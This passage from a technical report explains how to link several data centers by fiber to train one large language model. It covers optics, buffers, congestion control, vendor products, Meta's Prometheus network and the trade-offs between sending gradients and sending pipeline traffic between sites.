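cross-site efficiency = tokens per second together ÷ sum of tokens per second at each site alone

Suppose two sites each process 10 million tokens per second when they train separately, and 18.5 million in total when they train one model together. Their cross-site efficiency is then 92.5 percent. If the joint run also has 97 percent goodput, the two sites do about 90 percent as much useful work as they would if they trained separately without failures.

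The comparison also has to include how well the model learns, because some ways of reducing network traffic make each token less useful. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model on three supercomputers that exchanged updates only once every 1,000 steps. Communication added just 6 percent overhead, but after 20,000 steps the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A fair test would compare how long each arrangement takes to reach the same prediction error, rather than how many tokens it processes.

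## Choosing fibre, optics and routers to link the sites

A developer training across several sites has to build or rent the links between them. Data leaving a site passes through a router, a transceiver that turns it into light, and equipment that combines many light signals onto one optical fiber. The far site reverses these steps. The delay depends mostly on the length of the fiber, and the bandwidth depends on the number of fibers and the number of signals on each.

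### Fiber and wavelengths

A developer can bury its own fiber or lease *dark fiber*, which a telecom company has laid but not connected to any equipment. Either way, the developer chooses the optics and can replace them later to add capacity. It can also buy capacity from a company that operates the whole route. Converge Digest's *Nokia ICE7 Drives 100 Tbps Optical Corridor Across the Midwest* describes such a route from a data center development in North Dakota to Chicago. It starts at 100 Tb/s and can expand to 400 Tb/s.

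WhiteFiber, which rents out GPUs, joins two data centers 83 km apart with 12 strands of dark fiber (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Larger links may need new cable. Most of Meta's AI links require construction because they need so much fiber, according to its *10X Backbone* (2025).

A fiber pair has one strand for each direction. *Wavelength multiplexing* puts many signals on the same pair by giving each one a slightly different color of light. Meta puts 64 signals of 800 Gb/s on a pair, for a total of 51.2 Tb/s. At that capacity, a link of 1,000 Tb/s needs 20 pairs, instead of the 1,250 it would need with one signal per pair.

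Meta chooses its optics by distance:

| Distance | Type of transceiver | 800 Gb/s signals per fiber pair |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km | FR | 1 |
| Up to 10 km | LR | 1 |
| More than 10 km | ZR, with multiplexing and amplifiers | 64 |

The standard range of FR transceivers is 2 km. Meta reaches 3 km by making different assumptions about signal loss and the number of connectors.

An operator can also upgrade one wavelength at a time. IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T sets 1.6 Tbps long distance speed record* (2025) describes a test in which AT&T sent 1.6 Tb/s on a single wavelength over 296 km of fiber. Other wavelengths on the same route carried customer traffic at 100 and 400 Gb/s.

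### Optics and amplifiers

Short-range transceivers encode data in the brightness of the light. *Coherent* transceivers also use its phase and polarization, and a processor at the receiving end corrects the distortion that builds up along the fiber. Coherent transceivers reach much farther but cost more and use more power. Counterpoint Research's *Counterpoint Conversations* describes a newer type, "coherent-lite", that falls between the two.

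Operators used to put coherent optics in separate boxes called transponders, but ZR and ZR+ transceivers plug directly into a router. At Meta, a transponder drew up to 2 kilowatts for 4.8 to 6.4 Tb/s, while each ZR transceiver adds 10 to 15 watts to the router's power draw. Meta puts the overall saving at 80 to 90 percent.

The reach of a coherent transceiver depends on its speed, because a faster signal is usually more sensitive to noise. Marvell (2026) gives these ranges for the optics it announced in March:

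| Transceiver | Speed | Claimed reach |
|---|---|---|
| COLORZ 1600 | 1,600 Gb/s | 1,000 km |
| New COLORZ 800 | 800 Gb/s | 1,000 km |
| New COLORZ 800 | 600 Gb/s | 2,000 km |
| New COLORZ 800 | 400 Gb/s | 3,000 km |

These are vendor claims for products that Marvell expected to start sending to customers as samples in the second half of 2026. At 400 Gb/s, a developer would need twice as many transceivers and router ports as at 800 Gb/s for the same total bandwidth. Better encoding can extend the range without reducing speed. Marvell says one such technique extended the range of an earlier COLORZ 800 from 500 to 1,000 km.

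Light also loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer in ordinary fiber, so only about 1 percent of it remains after 100 km. Optical amplifiers strengthen all the wavelengths at once without converting them to electrical signals, but they add noise.

Meta's design needs amplifier sites along the route once a link is longer than 150 km. With so many fiber pairs, these sites would be large, and getting permits and building them would take time. Meta's first AI links are short enough to avoid them. For a developer choosing between sites 140 and 160 km away, the need for an amplifier site could matter much more than the extra 0.1 milliseconds of delay in each direction.

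### Delay and data in flight

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of glass fiber, so a signal and its reply take twice that:

round-trip time in microseconds ≈ 10 × length of the fiber in km

The length of the fibre route matters, and it can be much greater than the straight-line distance between the sites. AT&T's 296 km route connects Newark and Philadelphia, which are roughly 120 km apart.

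The sender gets no acknowledgment of its data until at least one round trip has passed. To keep a link full, it has to go on sending during that time. The amount it sends before the first acknowledgment arrives is the *data in flight*, which engineers also call the bandwidth-delay product:

data in flight = bandwidth × round-trip time

The US research network Internet2 and one of its industry members built a 57.6 Tb/s link between data centers 300 km apart, according to Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research*. The table compares this link, with an assumed fiber length of 300 km, to WhiteFiber's link and to single router ports.

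| Link | Bandwidth | Length | Round-trip time | Data in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One port, nearby building | 0.8 Tb/s | 1 km | 0.01 ms | 1 MB |
| One port, distant site | 0.8 Tb/s | 100 km | 1 ms | 100 MB |
| WhiteFiber | 136 Tb/s | 83 km | 0.9 ms | 15.3 GB |
| Internet2 | 57.6 Tb/s | 300 km | 3 ms | 21.6 GB |

Internet2's link has less than half the bandwidth of WhiteFiber's but more data in flight, because it is over three times as long.

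**Hollow-core fiber** guides light through air instead of glass, which cuts the delay by a third, to about 3.3 microseconds per kilometer. Over 83 km, the round trip would fall from 0.83 to about 0.55 milliseconds. Over the roughly 1,130 km between Microsoft's Fairwater sites, the one-way delay would fall from 5.6 to about 3.8 milliseconds.

This saving would barely speed up a large exchange of gradients. Moving the 810 GB of gradients for Llama 3.1 over a 136 Tb/s link takes about 48 milliseconds, whatever the fiber. Hollow-core fiber would help more with exchanges that need many rounds. It would also let a developer consider sites 50 percent farther away within the same delay limit, which more than doubles the search area. *Inside the Secretive AWS Networking Lab* (Kennedy, 2026) shows a model of hollow-core fiber in a lab at Amazon's cloud business, but that does not mean Amazon links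 AI sites with it.

### The WhiteFiber link

WhiteFiber began selling access to its two-site cluster, Continuum, in October 2026. The sites are in Georgia, according to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI* (2026). DriveNets, which supplies the network, calls the project the first commercial deployment of its kind. WEKA supplies the storage, and its *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives the link's bandwidth as 136 Tb/s and its round-trip time as 0.9 milliseconds.

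These figures are consistent with the physics:

1. A round trip through 83 km of glass takes 0.83 milliseconds. That leaves 0.07 milliseconds for the equipment at the two ends.
2. A bandwidth of 136 Tb/s is 17 terabytes per second. In 0.9 milliseconds, the senders transmit 15.3 GB. At any moment, about half of that is inside the glass, and the rest has arrived but the senders have not yet received the acknowledgments.
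3. At 800 Gb/s per port, the link needs 170 ports at each end. Each port has 90 MB in flight.

The 12 strands make six pairs, so each pair carries about 23 Tb/s. With Meta's 64 signals per pair, the same fiber could carry about 307 Tb/s. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* reports that WhiteFiber's earlier tests reached 111.2 Tb/s using only part of the fiber's spectrum, which left room for more capacity.

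The bandwidth and delay figures come from WhiteFiber and its suppliers. They describe the link, not how efficiently a model trains over it. For example, a sender that transmitted 512 KB and waited for an acknowledgment before sending more would use less than 1 percent of an 800 Gb/s port. To fill the port, the sender needs about 176 such pieces in flight at once.

### What happens when the link is congested

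Congestion is harder to control on a long link because warnings take longer to reach the senders. If the GPUs at one site send 10 percent more than WhiteFiber's link can carry, the excess collects in the router at the entrance to the link. The router marks passing packets to signal congestion, a method known as ECN, but the marks have to reach the far site before the receivers can report them to the senders. By the time the senders slow down, 0.9 milliseconds later, about 1.5 GB of excess data has arrived at the router, which has to discard packets if it cannot store the excess.

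*Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026) presents deep buffers as the way to give ECN time to take effect. A buffer is memory where a switch or router holds waiting packets. Deep-buffer routers have extra memory outside the main part of the chip and can hold gigabytes of packets.

**Lossless transport** adds another need for memory. RoCE works poorly when the network loses packets, so many RoCE networks use Priority Flow Control (PFC), which lets a switch tell its neighbor to pause:

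1. A queue in the router at the far site grows past a set limit.
2. The router sends a pause signal back over the link, which takes about 0.45 milliseconds to take effect at the near site.
3. The near router stops sending, but the data already in the fiber keeps arriving for another 0.45 milliseconds.

The far router therefore needs enough free memory for a full round trip of data, or 90 MB for every 800 Gb/s port. All 170 ports together need the whole 15.3 GB. Over a 1 km link, each port would need only 1 MB.

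Pauses can also spread. When the near router stops sending, its queues fill, and it may pause the switches behind it. Those switches also carry local traffic, so congestion on the long link can slow exchanges within the site. A deep buffer can let the near router hold the data instead of pausing the switches.

A deep buffer adds delay when it fills. Broadcom's older Jericho 2 chip had 8 GB of buffer memory and a capacity of 9.6 Tb/s, according to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*. Emptying a full buffer at that speed would take 6.7 milliseconds, as long as light takes to travel about 1,300 km of fiber.

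A developer can instead use a protocol that tolerates losses. MetaRoCE, Meta's packet-spraying protocol, does not use pause signals, and the sender resends only the packets that go missing. The receiver also sends each sender a message setting its share of the incoming bandwidth, so senders do not have to find the right speed by trial and error. But these messages still take a full round trip on a long link, and Meta lists fair sharing of busy long-distance links as future work.

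### Comparing the products

Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco sell products that manage congestion on long links in different ways. Marvell's optics carry the signal farther but don't manage congestion, so a developer could use them with a Cisco or Broadcom router.

**Nvidia Spectrum-XGS** uses the same shallow-buffer switches and NICs as Nvidia's network inside a data center. When two devices open a connection, the network records whether they are in the same data center. The switches then choose paths and the NICs set sending rates to suit the distance. Nvidia's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* argues that deep buffers fill and drain unpredictably, which makes delivery times vary and slows synchronous training.

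In Nvidia's own test between sites 10 km apart, all-reduce bandwidth was up to 1.9 times as high as on "off-the-shelf Ethernet", with the largest gains for large messages. Nvidia does not identify the equipment it compared against. At 10 km, an 800 Gb/s port has only 10 MB of data in flight, a ninth as much as on WhiteFiber's link, so the test is weak evidence for much longer distances. Nvidia's claim that sites can work together over any distance without losing performance is untested, and no congestion control can remove the delay of the fiber.

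**Broadcom Jericho4** is a router chip with deep buffers. Broadcom (2025) claims the chip can carry RoCE traffic without loss over more than 100 km. *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing* (Hertz, 2025) explains that the buffers absorb congestion on the long link so that pause signals do not spread into the data centers.

Jericho4 also combines four 800 Gb/s links into a single 3.2 Tb/s port, which Broadcom calls a HyperPort, so large transfers cannot collide on one link while the others are idle. Broadcom says that HyperPort improves utilization by up to 70 percent. A 70 percent gain is possible only if the separate links were running at no more than 59 percent of capacity. Packet spraying avoids many of the same collisions, so a network that already uses it would probably gain less.

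Broadcom also claims that Jericho4 can join more than a million accelerators. One system has up to 36,000 HyperPorts, with a total capacity of about 115,000 Tb/s. That is at most 115 Gb/s for each of a million accelerators, so the claim depends on most traffic staying inside each site. Broadcom announced in August 2025 that it was shipping the chip, but in the same announcement it described the chip as "sampling", the stage at which customers test early units.

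**Cisco's 8223 router** uses the 51.2 Tb/s P200 chip. Cisco (2025) describes a shared buffer on the chip that extends into a larger memory in the same package. The chip supports PFC and ECN, and can spread traffic packet by packet. For longer links or more ports, Cisco also sells a chassis that holds 18 P200 line cards and carries up to 518.4 Tb/s.

The 8223 has 64 ports of 800 Gb/s and works with coherent optics that reach up to 1,000 km, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The optics' range does not mean the router can prevent losses at that distance. If half the ports face a 1,000 km link, they can send 32 GB during one round trip. Building WhiteFiber's link with these routers would take six at each end, to provide 170 ports facing the link and 170 facing the data center.

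| Product | How it handles distance | Maker's claim | Evidence or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Spectrum-XGS | Sets paths and sending rates by distance | Works over any distance | Nvidia's own test at 10 km |
| Broadcom Jericho4 | Absorbs bursts in deep buffers and combines ports | No losses over more than 100 km | Vendor claim; samples in August 2025 |
| Cisco 8223 | Absorbs bursts in deep buffers | Works with optics that reach 1,000 km | Vendor claim; P200 systems shipping in October 2026 |
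| Marvell COLORZ 1600 | Corrects distortion of the signal | 1.6 Tb/s over 1,000 km | Vendor claim; samples due in late 2026 |

Cisco's newer G300 chip has twice the capacity of the P200 but does not replace it. TechInformed's *Cisco launches G300 chip and extends AgenticOps* describes the G300 as a chip for switches inside data centers. *Cisco Systems scales programmable AI network capacity with new silicon* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cisco was shipping both G300 and P200 systems in October.

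ZK Research's *Cisco’s 51.2T Silicon One P200 chip brings scale-across to distributed AI* contrasts Cisco's deep buffers with Nvidia's shallow ones. Deep buffers suit ordinary RoCE over 100 km or more better, because a lossless link needs about 100 MB of free memory per port at that distance. Shallow buffers are more plausible over a few kilometers, or with a protocol that tolerates losses. Neither Broadcom's announcement nor Cisco's P200 data sheet gives the buffer size, so a buyer should ask for it and compare it with the amount of data in flight on the planned route.

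### Meta's network for Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is already running and will grow to 1 GW, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. It occupies several buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the layer of large routers that joins them, which Meta calls backend aggregation (BAG). Data moves between buildings as follows:

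1. A GPU sends data through the network in its own building. Some buildings use Meta's scheduled fabric. Others use a non-scheduled fabric, a three-tier network of ordinary switches with shallow buffers.
2. The building's network passes the data to the BAG routers. Scheduled fabrics do this through a special group of switches in each building, while non-scheduled fabrics connect their top-tier switches directly.
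3. The BAG routers forward the data to another building, or to the BAG routers of another region.

Meta's example of a scheduled network joins five buildings. The links from the buildings to the BAG routers are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5:1, and the ratio in its non-scheduled example is 4.98:1. Links between BAG routers in different regions can also be oversubscribed, by varying amounts.

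Each pair of regions has 16 to 48 petabits per second (Pb/s, or 1,000 terabits per second) between its BAG routers. At 16 Pb/s, about 90,000 GPUs could each send 178 Gb/s to the other region, the same bandwidth that 4.5:1 oversubscription leaves each GPU. The table estimates the equipment at each end, assuming that the figures count traffic in one direction and that half of each BAG router's ports serve the link. Each router has up to 432 ports of 800 Gb/s.

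| | 16 Pb/s | 48 Pb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 800 Gb/s ports on the link | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| BAG routers | 93 | 278 |
| Fiber pairs with 64 signals each | 313 | 938 |
| Fiber pairs without multiplexing | 20,000 | 60,000 |

At this scale, the choice of optics also affects how much power is left for GPUs. For 16 Pb/s, 20,000 ZR plugs would add 0.2 to 0.3 MW at each end, while separate transponders could draw 5 to 7 MW.

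*Building Prometheus* does not give the distances between buildings or regions, but Meta's account of its AI backbone, published four months earlier, indicates the range. Meta's engineers look for new sites as close as possible to existing ones, and the first links are under 150 km. The capacity between a single pair of sites is twice that of the global backbone Meta built over the previous ten years.

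At 150 km, a 16 Pb/s link would have 3 TB in flight, or 150 MB per port. Meta therefore uses deep-buffer routers, built with Broadcom's Jericho3 chips, for the long links. It places them close to the buildings they serve, so the shallow-buffer switches inside send data only a short distance.

Meta connects the BAG routers of two regions in either a *planar* or a *spread* layout. In a planar layout, each router connects only to its counterpart in the other region, which is simple to manage but concentrates the effect of a failure. In a spread layout, each router connects to several others, so traffic has more paths around a fault. The routers send less traffic along routes that have lost capacity, and they encrypt data sent between regions.

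The design is still changing. Meta chose deep buffers partly to support PFC, which MetaRoCE no longer needs. In October 2026, Sunkad and Baldonado reported that Meta had also built regional backbones for longer distances using SRv6, a standard that lets a sender specify a packet's route.

### How links go wrong

*Scale Across*, by Broadcom engineer Kumar, explains why methods designed for a single data center work less well over long links. Congestion control usually assumes similar delays for all traffic, but with two sites, local messages return in microseconds and remote ones in milliseconds. The two kinds of traffic therefore react to congestion at different speeds and may not share the network fairly.

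Packet trimming, in which a switch forwards only the header of a packet it has no room for, also works less well over a long link. If a switch at the sender's site trims a packet, the header has to cross the link and the receiver's request for the missing data has to cross back, so the sender learns about congestion in its own building only after a full round trip. Trimming doesn't signal broken paths, so senders usually discover them only when a timer runs out.

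The table lists common faults and the signs an operator would see. Several of these signs follow from how the equipment works and are starting points for diagnosis.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Cut fiber | Every wavelength on the pair loses its signal at once |
| Failing transceiver | Errors rise on one wavelength while the others stay normal |
| Failing amplifier | Errors rise on many wavelengths together |
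| Too little data in flight | Low throughput with no losses and almost no queues |
| Too many senders at the entrance to the link | A growing queue in the near router while the receivers have spare capacity |
| Spreading pauses | Pause counts rise inside a site, and local traffic slows too |
| Colliding transfers | Some ports are full while others on the same route are nearly idle |
| Buffers that stay full | Round-trip time well above the fiber's minimum, with few losses |
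| Broken path that senders have not detected | Transfers stop for a fixed time, then resume |
| Router that accepts packets but does not forward them | The port appears to work, but the far end receives fewer packets than the near end sent |

Meta uses optical switches that move traffic to a second fiber when the first one breaks, which takes fewer router ports than keeping spare connections. However, this can hide a fault because the routers cannot detect whether the backup is still available, so Meta needs separate monitoring. Without it, an operator might not notice the first cut until a second one took down the link. A sudden, lasting change in the minimum round-trip time is a useful clue that traffic has moved to the backup, because the two routes are rarely the same length. An extra 20 km of fiber adds 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip.

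An operator can check for many of these problems before training starts. The round-trip time on an idle link gives a minimum to compare later measurements against. Filling the link with traffic from many GPUs at once, while both sites also run local exchanges, shows whether the buffers are large enough and whether pauses spread. Disconnecting one fibre during that test shows how long the traffic takes to recover.

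## Dividing one training run between sites

A developer splitting a training run between two linked sites must choose which exchanges cross the link. Tensor and expert exchanges happen too often to leave a site, so the choice is between gradients and pipeline traffic.

The calculations below assume that a model with 400 billion parameters trains on 4,096 H100 GPUs, half at each of two sites joined by 1,000 km of fiber. As with Llama 3.1, each replica uses 128 GPUs in a 16-stage pipeline, so each site has 16 replicas. Each step takes 20 seconds of computing, about as long as a normal step in the Meta tests that Salpekar and colleagues describe. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the GPUs process about 13 million tokens per step. Each replica divides its share into about 50 *micro-batches* of 8,192 tokens, which it runs through the model one after another.

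### What stays inside a site

If the developer used tensor parallelism to split every layer of a 100-layer model between the two sites, each micro-batch would need 400 tensor all-reduces. Over 1,000 km, each ring all-reduce would take at least one round trip of 10 milliseconds, so network delay alone would add at least four seconds to each micro-batch's forward and backward passes.

The amount of data is an even bigger problem. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1, each all-reduce carries 16,384 two-byte numbers per token. For 13 million tokens and 400 all-reduces, that comes to about 170 terabytes (TB) in each direction per step. A 10 Tb/s link would take 136 seconds to move it.

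Expert exchanges also recur in every layer that contains experts. *HybridEP* (2025) describes reducing this traffic by sending some experts to the tokens instead of sending all tokens to the experts. The method was up to 5.6 times as fast as other mixture-of-experts training systems when bandwidth was limited. That comparison does not show that splitting experts between sites is better than keeping them together.

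The usual solution is to fit each replica inside one site and send only gradients between sites. Google did this for its first Gemini models, according to *Gemini*. A replica in the example needs only 128 GPUs, so it fits easily.

### How long the gradients take

The GPUs should add up the gradients within each site before sending anything over the long link. Nvidia calls this a hierarchical all-reduce. In the example, it works as follows:

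1. The 16 replicas at each site add their gradients together. Each of the site's 2,048 GPUs ends up with the site's total for a different slice of the model, about 390 MB.
2. Each GPU combines its slice with the matching slice at the other site. The 2,048 exchanges run in parallel, and together they send 800 GB in each direction.
3. The GPUs at each site share the finished slices with one another.

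An ordinary ring through all 32 replicas would send about 1,550 GB between the sites in each direction, even if it crossed only once each way. If it alternated between sites at every hop, it would send about 25 TB each way.

Nvidia's software also keeps a full copy of the optimizer state at each site, divided among the GPUs there, so they can update the weights without fetching any of that state over the long link.

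The second step can use a ring all-reduce for any number of sites, *S*, with each site taking the place of one GPU in the ring. Each site sends 1/*S* of the gradients in each of 2(*S* − 1) rounds:

exchange time ≈ 2(*S* − 1)/*S* × gradient size ÷ bandwidth + 2(*S* − 1) × one-way delay

Here, bandwidth is the one-way capacity between neighboring sites. For two sites, the first fraction equals one and the delay is one round trip. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) uses the same expression for this case.

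Each site in the example therefore sends 400 billion × 2 bytes = 800 GB. Each would send 1,200 GB with four sites and 1,440 GB with ten. The amount stays below 1,600 GB however many sites take part. If the sites send data both ways around a closed ring, as in Epoch AI's 23-site design, each direction carries half as much.

The formula does not include the number of GPUs. If the developer doubled the GPUs at each site and kept the same batch size, computing would take 10 seconds instead of 20, but the sites would still exchange 800 GB. The sites would then need twice the bandwidth to keep the exchange to the same share of the step.

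### Bandwidth and distance

The table shows the example at four bandwidths. The last column assumes that the sites start sending gradients before they finish computing, as explained below.

| Bandwidth between sites | Exchange | Step with no overlap | Step with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Tb/s | 0.64 seconds | 20.6 seconds | 20.0 seconds |
| 1 Tb/s | 6.4 seconds | 26.4 seconds | 23 seconds |
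| 400 Gb/s | 16 seconds | 36 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 100 Mb/s | About 18 hours | About 18 hours | About 18 hours |

If each GPU had a 400 Gb/s NIC, a 10 Tb/s link could carry only about 1 percent of what the NICs at one site could send. A 400 Gb/s link would match the capacity of one NIC. Training this way is impossible at 100 Mb/s, a speed similar to a home internet connection, so a developer with such a link would need a method that exchanges data far less often.

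One site alone would take 40 seconds to process the same batch. At 400 Gb/s without overlap, adding the second site doubles the number of GPUs but shortens the step by only 10 percent. Below 320 Gb/s, the exchange takes more than 20 seconds, and the developer would finish sooner with one site.

Distance has much less effect than bandwidth. The times in the table leave out the delay, which is 10 milliseconds over 1,000 km. Moving the sites from 100 km apart to 1,000 km apart adds 9 milliseconds to a 20-second step, or less than 0.05 percent. Cutting the bandwidth from 10 to 5 Tb/s adds 640 milliseconds. At 1,000 km, the delay would equal the transfer time only if the link carried 640 Tb/s.

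This result depends on sending the gradients as a continuous stream. If the software split them into 100 pieces and waited for a round trip after each one, the waits would add one second.

### When computing hides the exchange

At 400 Gb/s, the exchange takes 16 seconds and the computing takes 20, but the two can barely overlap. Each replica adds up its gradients over all 50 micro-batches, and none of the totals are final until the last micro-batch's backward pass.

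The backward pass starts at the end of the model, so the last layers' gradients are ready first. Chen and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes 109 milliseconds on each of the 16 stages of a model like Llama 3.1. A backward pass takes about twice as long, or 3.5 seconds for all 16 stages. The sites can start sending gradients when the first of these stages to finish is done, about 3.3 seconds before the backward pass ends.

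At 10 Tb/s, the link can send each stage's gradients before the next stage finishes. When the GPUs finish computing, only the last stage's gradients remain to be sent, which takes about 0.04 seconds. At 400 Gb/s, nearly 13 seconds of the exchange remain at that point. These estimates assume that adding up gradients within each site takes very little time.

Local traffic can also delay gradients arriving from another site. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) simulated two sites with 32 GPUs each and a one-way delay of five milliseconds. A 250 MB gradient transfer reached a switch during a 4 GB expert exchange, which had priority. The switch ran out of buffer space and dropped about 91 percent of the gradient packets. The sender had to resend them over the long link, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds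 instead of 19.8.

The paper proposes storing those packets in spare memory at the destination and forwarding them once the local exchange ends. In its training simulations, this shortened the time per micro-batch by up to 14 percent and the whole step by up to about 5 percent, although the abstract gives the 14 percent figure for the whole step. An operator can look for this problem by checking whether traffic from the other site loses packets during local expert exchanges.

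### Sending pipeline traffic instead

The developer could instead split each of the 32 replicas in half, with the first eight pipeline stages at site A and the last eight at site B. Each group of GPUs that shares weight gradients would then be within one site, so only activations and their gradients would cross the link.

In the example, A sends B about 430 GB of activations for 13 million tokens in each step, and B sends back the same amount of gradients. That is a little over half of the 800 GB that data parallelism sends each way. The traffic is also spread over the whole step instead of bunching at the end. A 400 Gb/s link would be busy for less than nine of the 20 seconds, so most of the traffic could move while the GPUs compute.

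Pipeline traffic grows with the number of tokens, while gradient traffic grows with the number of parameters. For two sites and numbers of the same precision, the two are equal when:

tokens per step = parameters ÷ model width

In the example, with a width of 16,384, the two methods send equal amounts of data at a batch size of about 24 million tokens. If the developer used four times as many GPUs and a batch of 52 million tokens, pipeline parallelism would send 1.7 TB each way, over twice as much as data parallelism. Mixture-of-experts models have many parameters for their width, which favors pipeline parallelism. For DeepSeek-V3, the two methods send equal amounts at about 96 million tokens, well above its largest batch of 63 million.

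The drawback of a pipeline is that every micro-batch has to cross the link twice. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, explain how the delay builds up under the usual schedule, in which each stage alternates between forward and backward passes:

1. Site A sends the activations for one micro-batch to site B and works on others while it waits.
2. Site B finishes the forward pass, starts the backward pass and sends the result back.
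3. Site A can have only a set number of micro-batches in progress. If the result arrives late, A has to wait before it starts another.
4. The next forward pass therefore reaches B late, which delays a later result, and the gap repeats throughout the step.

In the worst case, each of the 50 micro-batches would wait for a full round trip. Over 1,000 km, this would add half a second to the step, compared with 10 milliseconds for a single exchange of gradients.

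Site A can avoid the gaps by starting more forward passes before the first result comes back. Dai and colleagues calculate how much one-way communication time this hides:

time hidden = extra micro-batches × (forward time + backward time) ÷ 2

A micro-batch takes 109 milliseconds for the forward pass and about 220 for the backward pass, and each extra micro-batch hides about 165 milliseconds of transfer time. If all 32 replicas send the activations for one micro-batch at once, the transfer takes about 172 milliseconds over a 400 Gb/s link, plus five milliseconds of delay. Two extra micro-batches would hide this, and one would be enough at 10 Tb/s. But the GPUs at site A must store the activations of every micro-batch in progress, so their available memory limits how many can be added.

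No schedule can make up for a link that is far too slow. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter model on a 200 Mb/s link. Sending 30 MB takes 1.2 seconds, while computing each micro-batch takes 50 milliseconds, so the GPUs would be idle about 96 percent of the time.

Pipelines also make the sites more dependent on each other, because every replica needs both sites. With data parallelism, each site has complete replicas, so one site could continue training if the link failed, provided the software allowed replicas to leave the job.

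In the example, data parallelism is the better choice at 10 Tb/s because almost all of the exchange already overlaps with computation. At 400 Gb/s, a pipeline could be considerably faster if the GPUs had enough spare memory.

### Measurements and simulations

Nvidia has trained models over links between separate sites, as have Dai and colleagues. Chen and colleagues added artificial delays to a single cluster of real GPUs and also simulated a larger system. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on simulation.

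| Study | Type of evidence | Set-up | Traffic between sites | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Measured between sites | 3,072 GPUs, two sites about 1,000 km apart | Gradients | Over 96 percent of single-site speed |
| Dai and colleagues | Measured between sites | 64 Huawei Ascend chips, three sites, 120 km links | Pipeline | Steps about 9.1 percent shorter than with the usual schedule |
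| Chen and colleagues, hardware test | Measured with artificial delays | 32 GPUs in one cluster | Pipeline | Steps up to 33.6 percent shorter than with existing schedules |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | Simulated | 8,192 GPUs, two sites | Pipeline or gradients | Pipeline up to 3.05 times as fast at 32 Gb/s |
| Papavasileiou and colleagues | Simulated | Up to 8,192 GPUs, two sites up to 1,000 km apart | Gradients | Training up to 26 times as long at 1,000 km |

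Nvidia's test is the best evidence that synchronous training can work over a long distance. Nvidia trained Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. GPU utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent. Because the number of GPUs stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of splitting them up.

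The round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the minimum for 1,000 km of fiber, so the route was probably much longer than the distance between the sites. Nvidia used the hierarchical all-reduce and split the exchange into chunks that overlapped with computing. At two bytes per gradient, the sites would have exchanged 680 GB per step, which takes 0.54 seconds at 10 Tb/s and 14 seconds at 400 Gb/s. Nvidia does not give the link's bandwidth or the length of a step, so a developer can't tell from the test how much bandwidth is needed to reach 96 percent.

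Nvidia also reports 3,072 GPUs but lists 375 servers with eight GPUs each, which makes 3,000. The discrepancy would affect the result only if the two runs used different numbers of GPUs.

GeoPipe tested models with 13 and 72 billion parameters. It kept tensor parallelism inside each server and spread the eight pipeline stages over three sites. The links had a total capacity of 3.2 Tb/s, which the researchers reduced in some tests. The improved schedule cut the share of time chips spent idle by up to 78.91 percent. This is consistent with a 9.1 percent shorter step if the chips had previously been idle about 11 percent of the time.

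Dai and colleagues compared two schedules on the same links and did not report a single-site run, so their results do not show how much splitting the chips between sites slowed training. The results also provide little evidence about long distances. A signal takes only 0.6 milliseconds to travel 120 km, so much of the idle time probably came from limited bandwidth.

**CrossPipe's hardware test** covered much longer delays, using a model with layers the size of those in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Chen and colleagues added up to 76 milliseconds to each transfer between the simulated sites, equivalent to about 15,000 km of fiber. The schedules could hide delay more easily than a lack of bandwidth. With extra memory for micro-batches in progress, the best schedule took 0.115 seconds per micro-batch at the longest delay with a mild bandwidth limit, compared with 0.108 seconds with no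 delay or bandwidth limit. When bandwidth was also severely restricted, the best time rose to 0.145 seconds.

The CrossPipe simulation of Llama 3.1 supports the same conclusion. Delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect, but bandwidth had a large one. At 512 Gb/s, training with a pipeline across two sites took 1.3 times as long as training at a single site. Above about 8 Tb/s, pipelines had almost no advantage over data parallelism.

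The figure of 3.05 may overstate the advantage of pipelines on slow links. With the simulated batch of about 17 million tokens, a pipeline would send 550 GB each way, compared with 810 GB for gradients. At 32 Gb/s, the pipeline would then be only about 1.6 times as fast as data parallelism. The simulation also assumed that data parallelism could not exchange gradients between sites while computing. Neither method would be practical at 32 Gb/s, since sending the gradients alone would take more than three minutes per step.

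**The fiber-delay simulation** by Papavasileiou and colleagues at Corning, which makes optical fiber, appears to contradict the other studies. They simulated training GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters and found that almost all the communication overlapped with computation at distances below 10 km. At 1,000 km, training the larger model on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km, or about 17 times as long with hollow-core fiber. On the slower A100 GPUs, it took about four times as long as at 0.3 km. In a smaller test with 256 GPUs, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap by no more than 0.66 percent. They concluded that sites should be 10 to 100 km apart.

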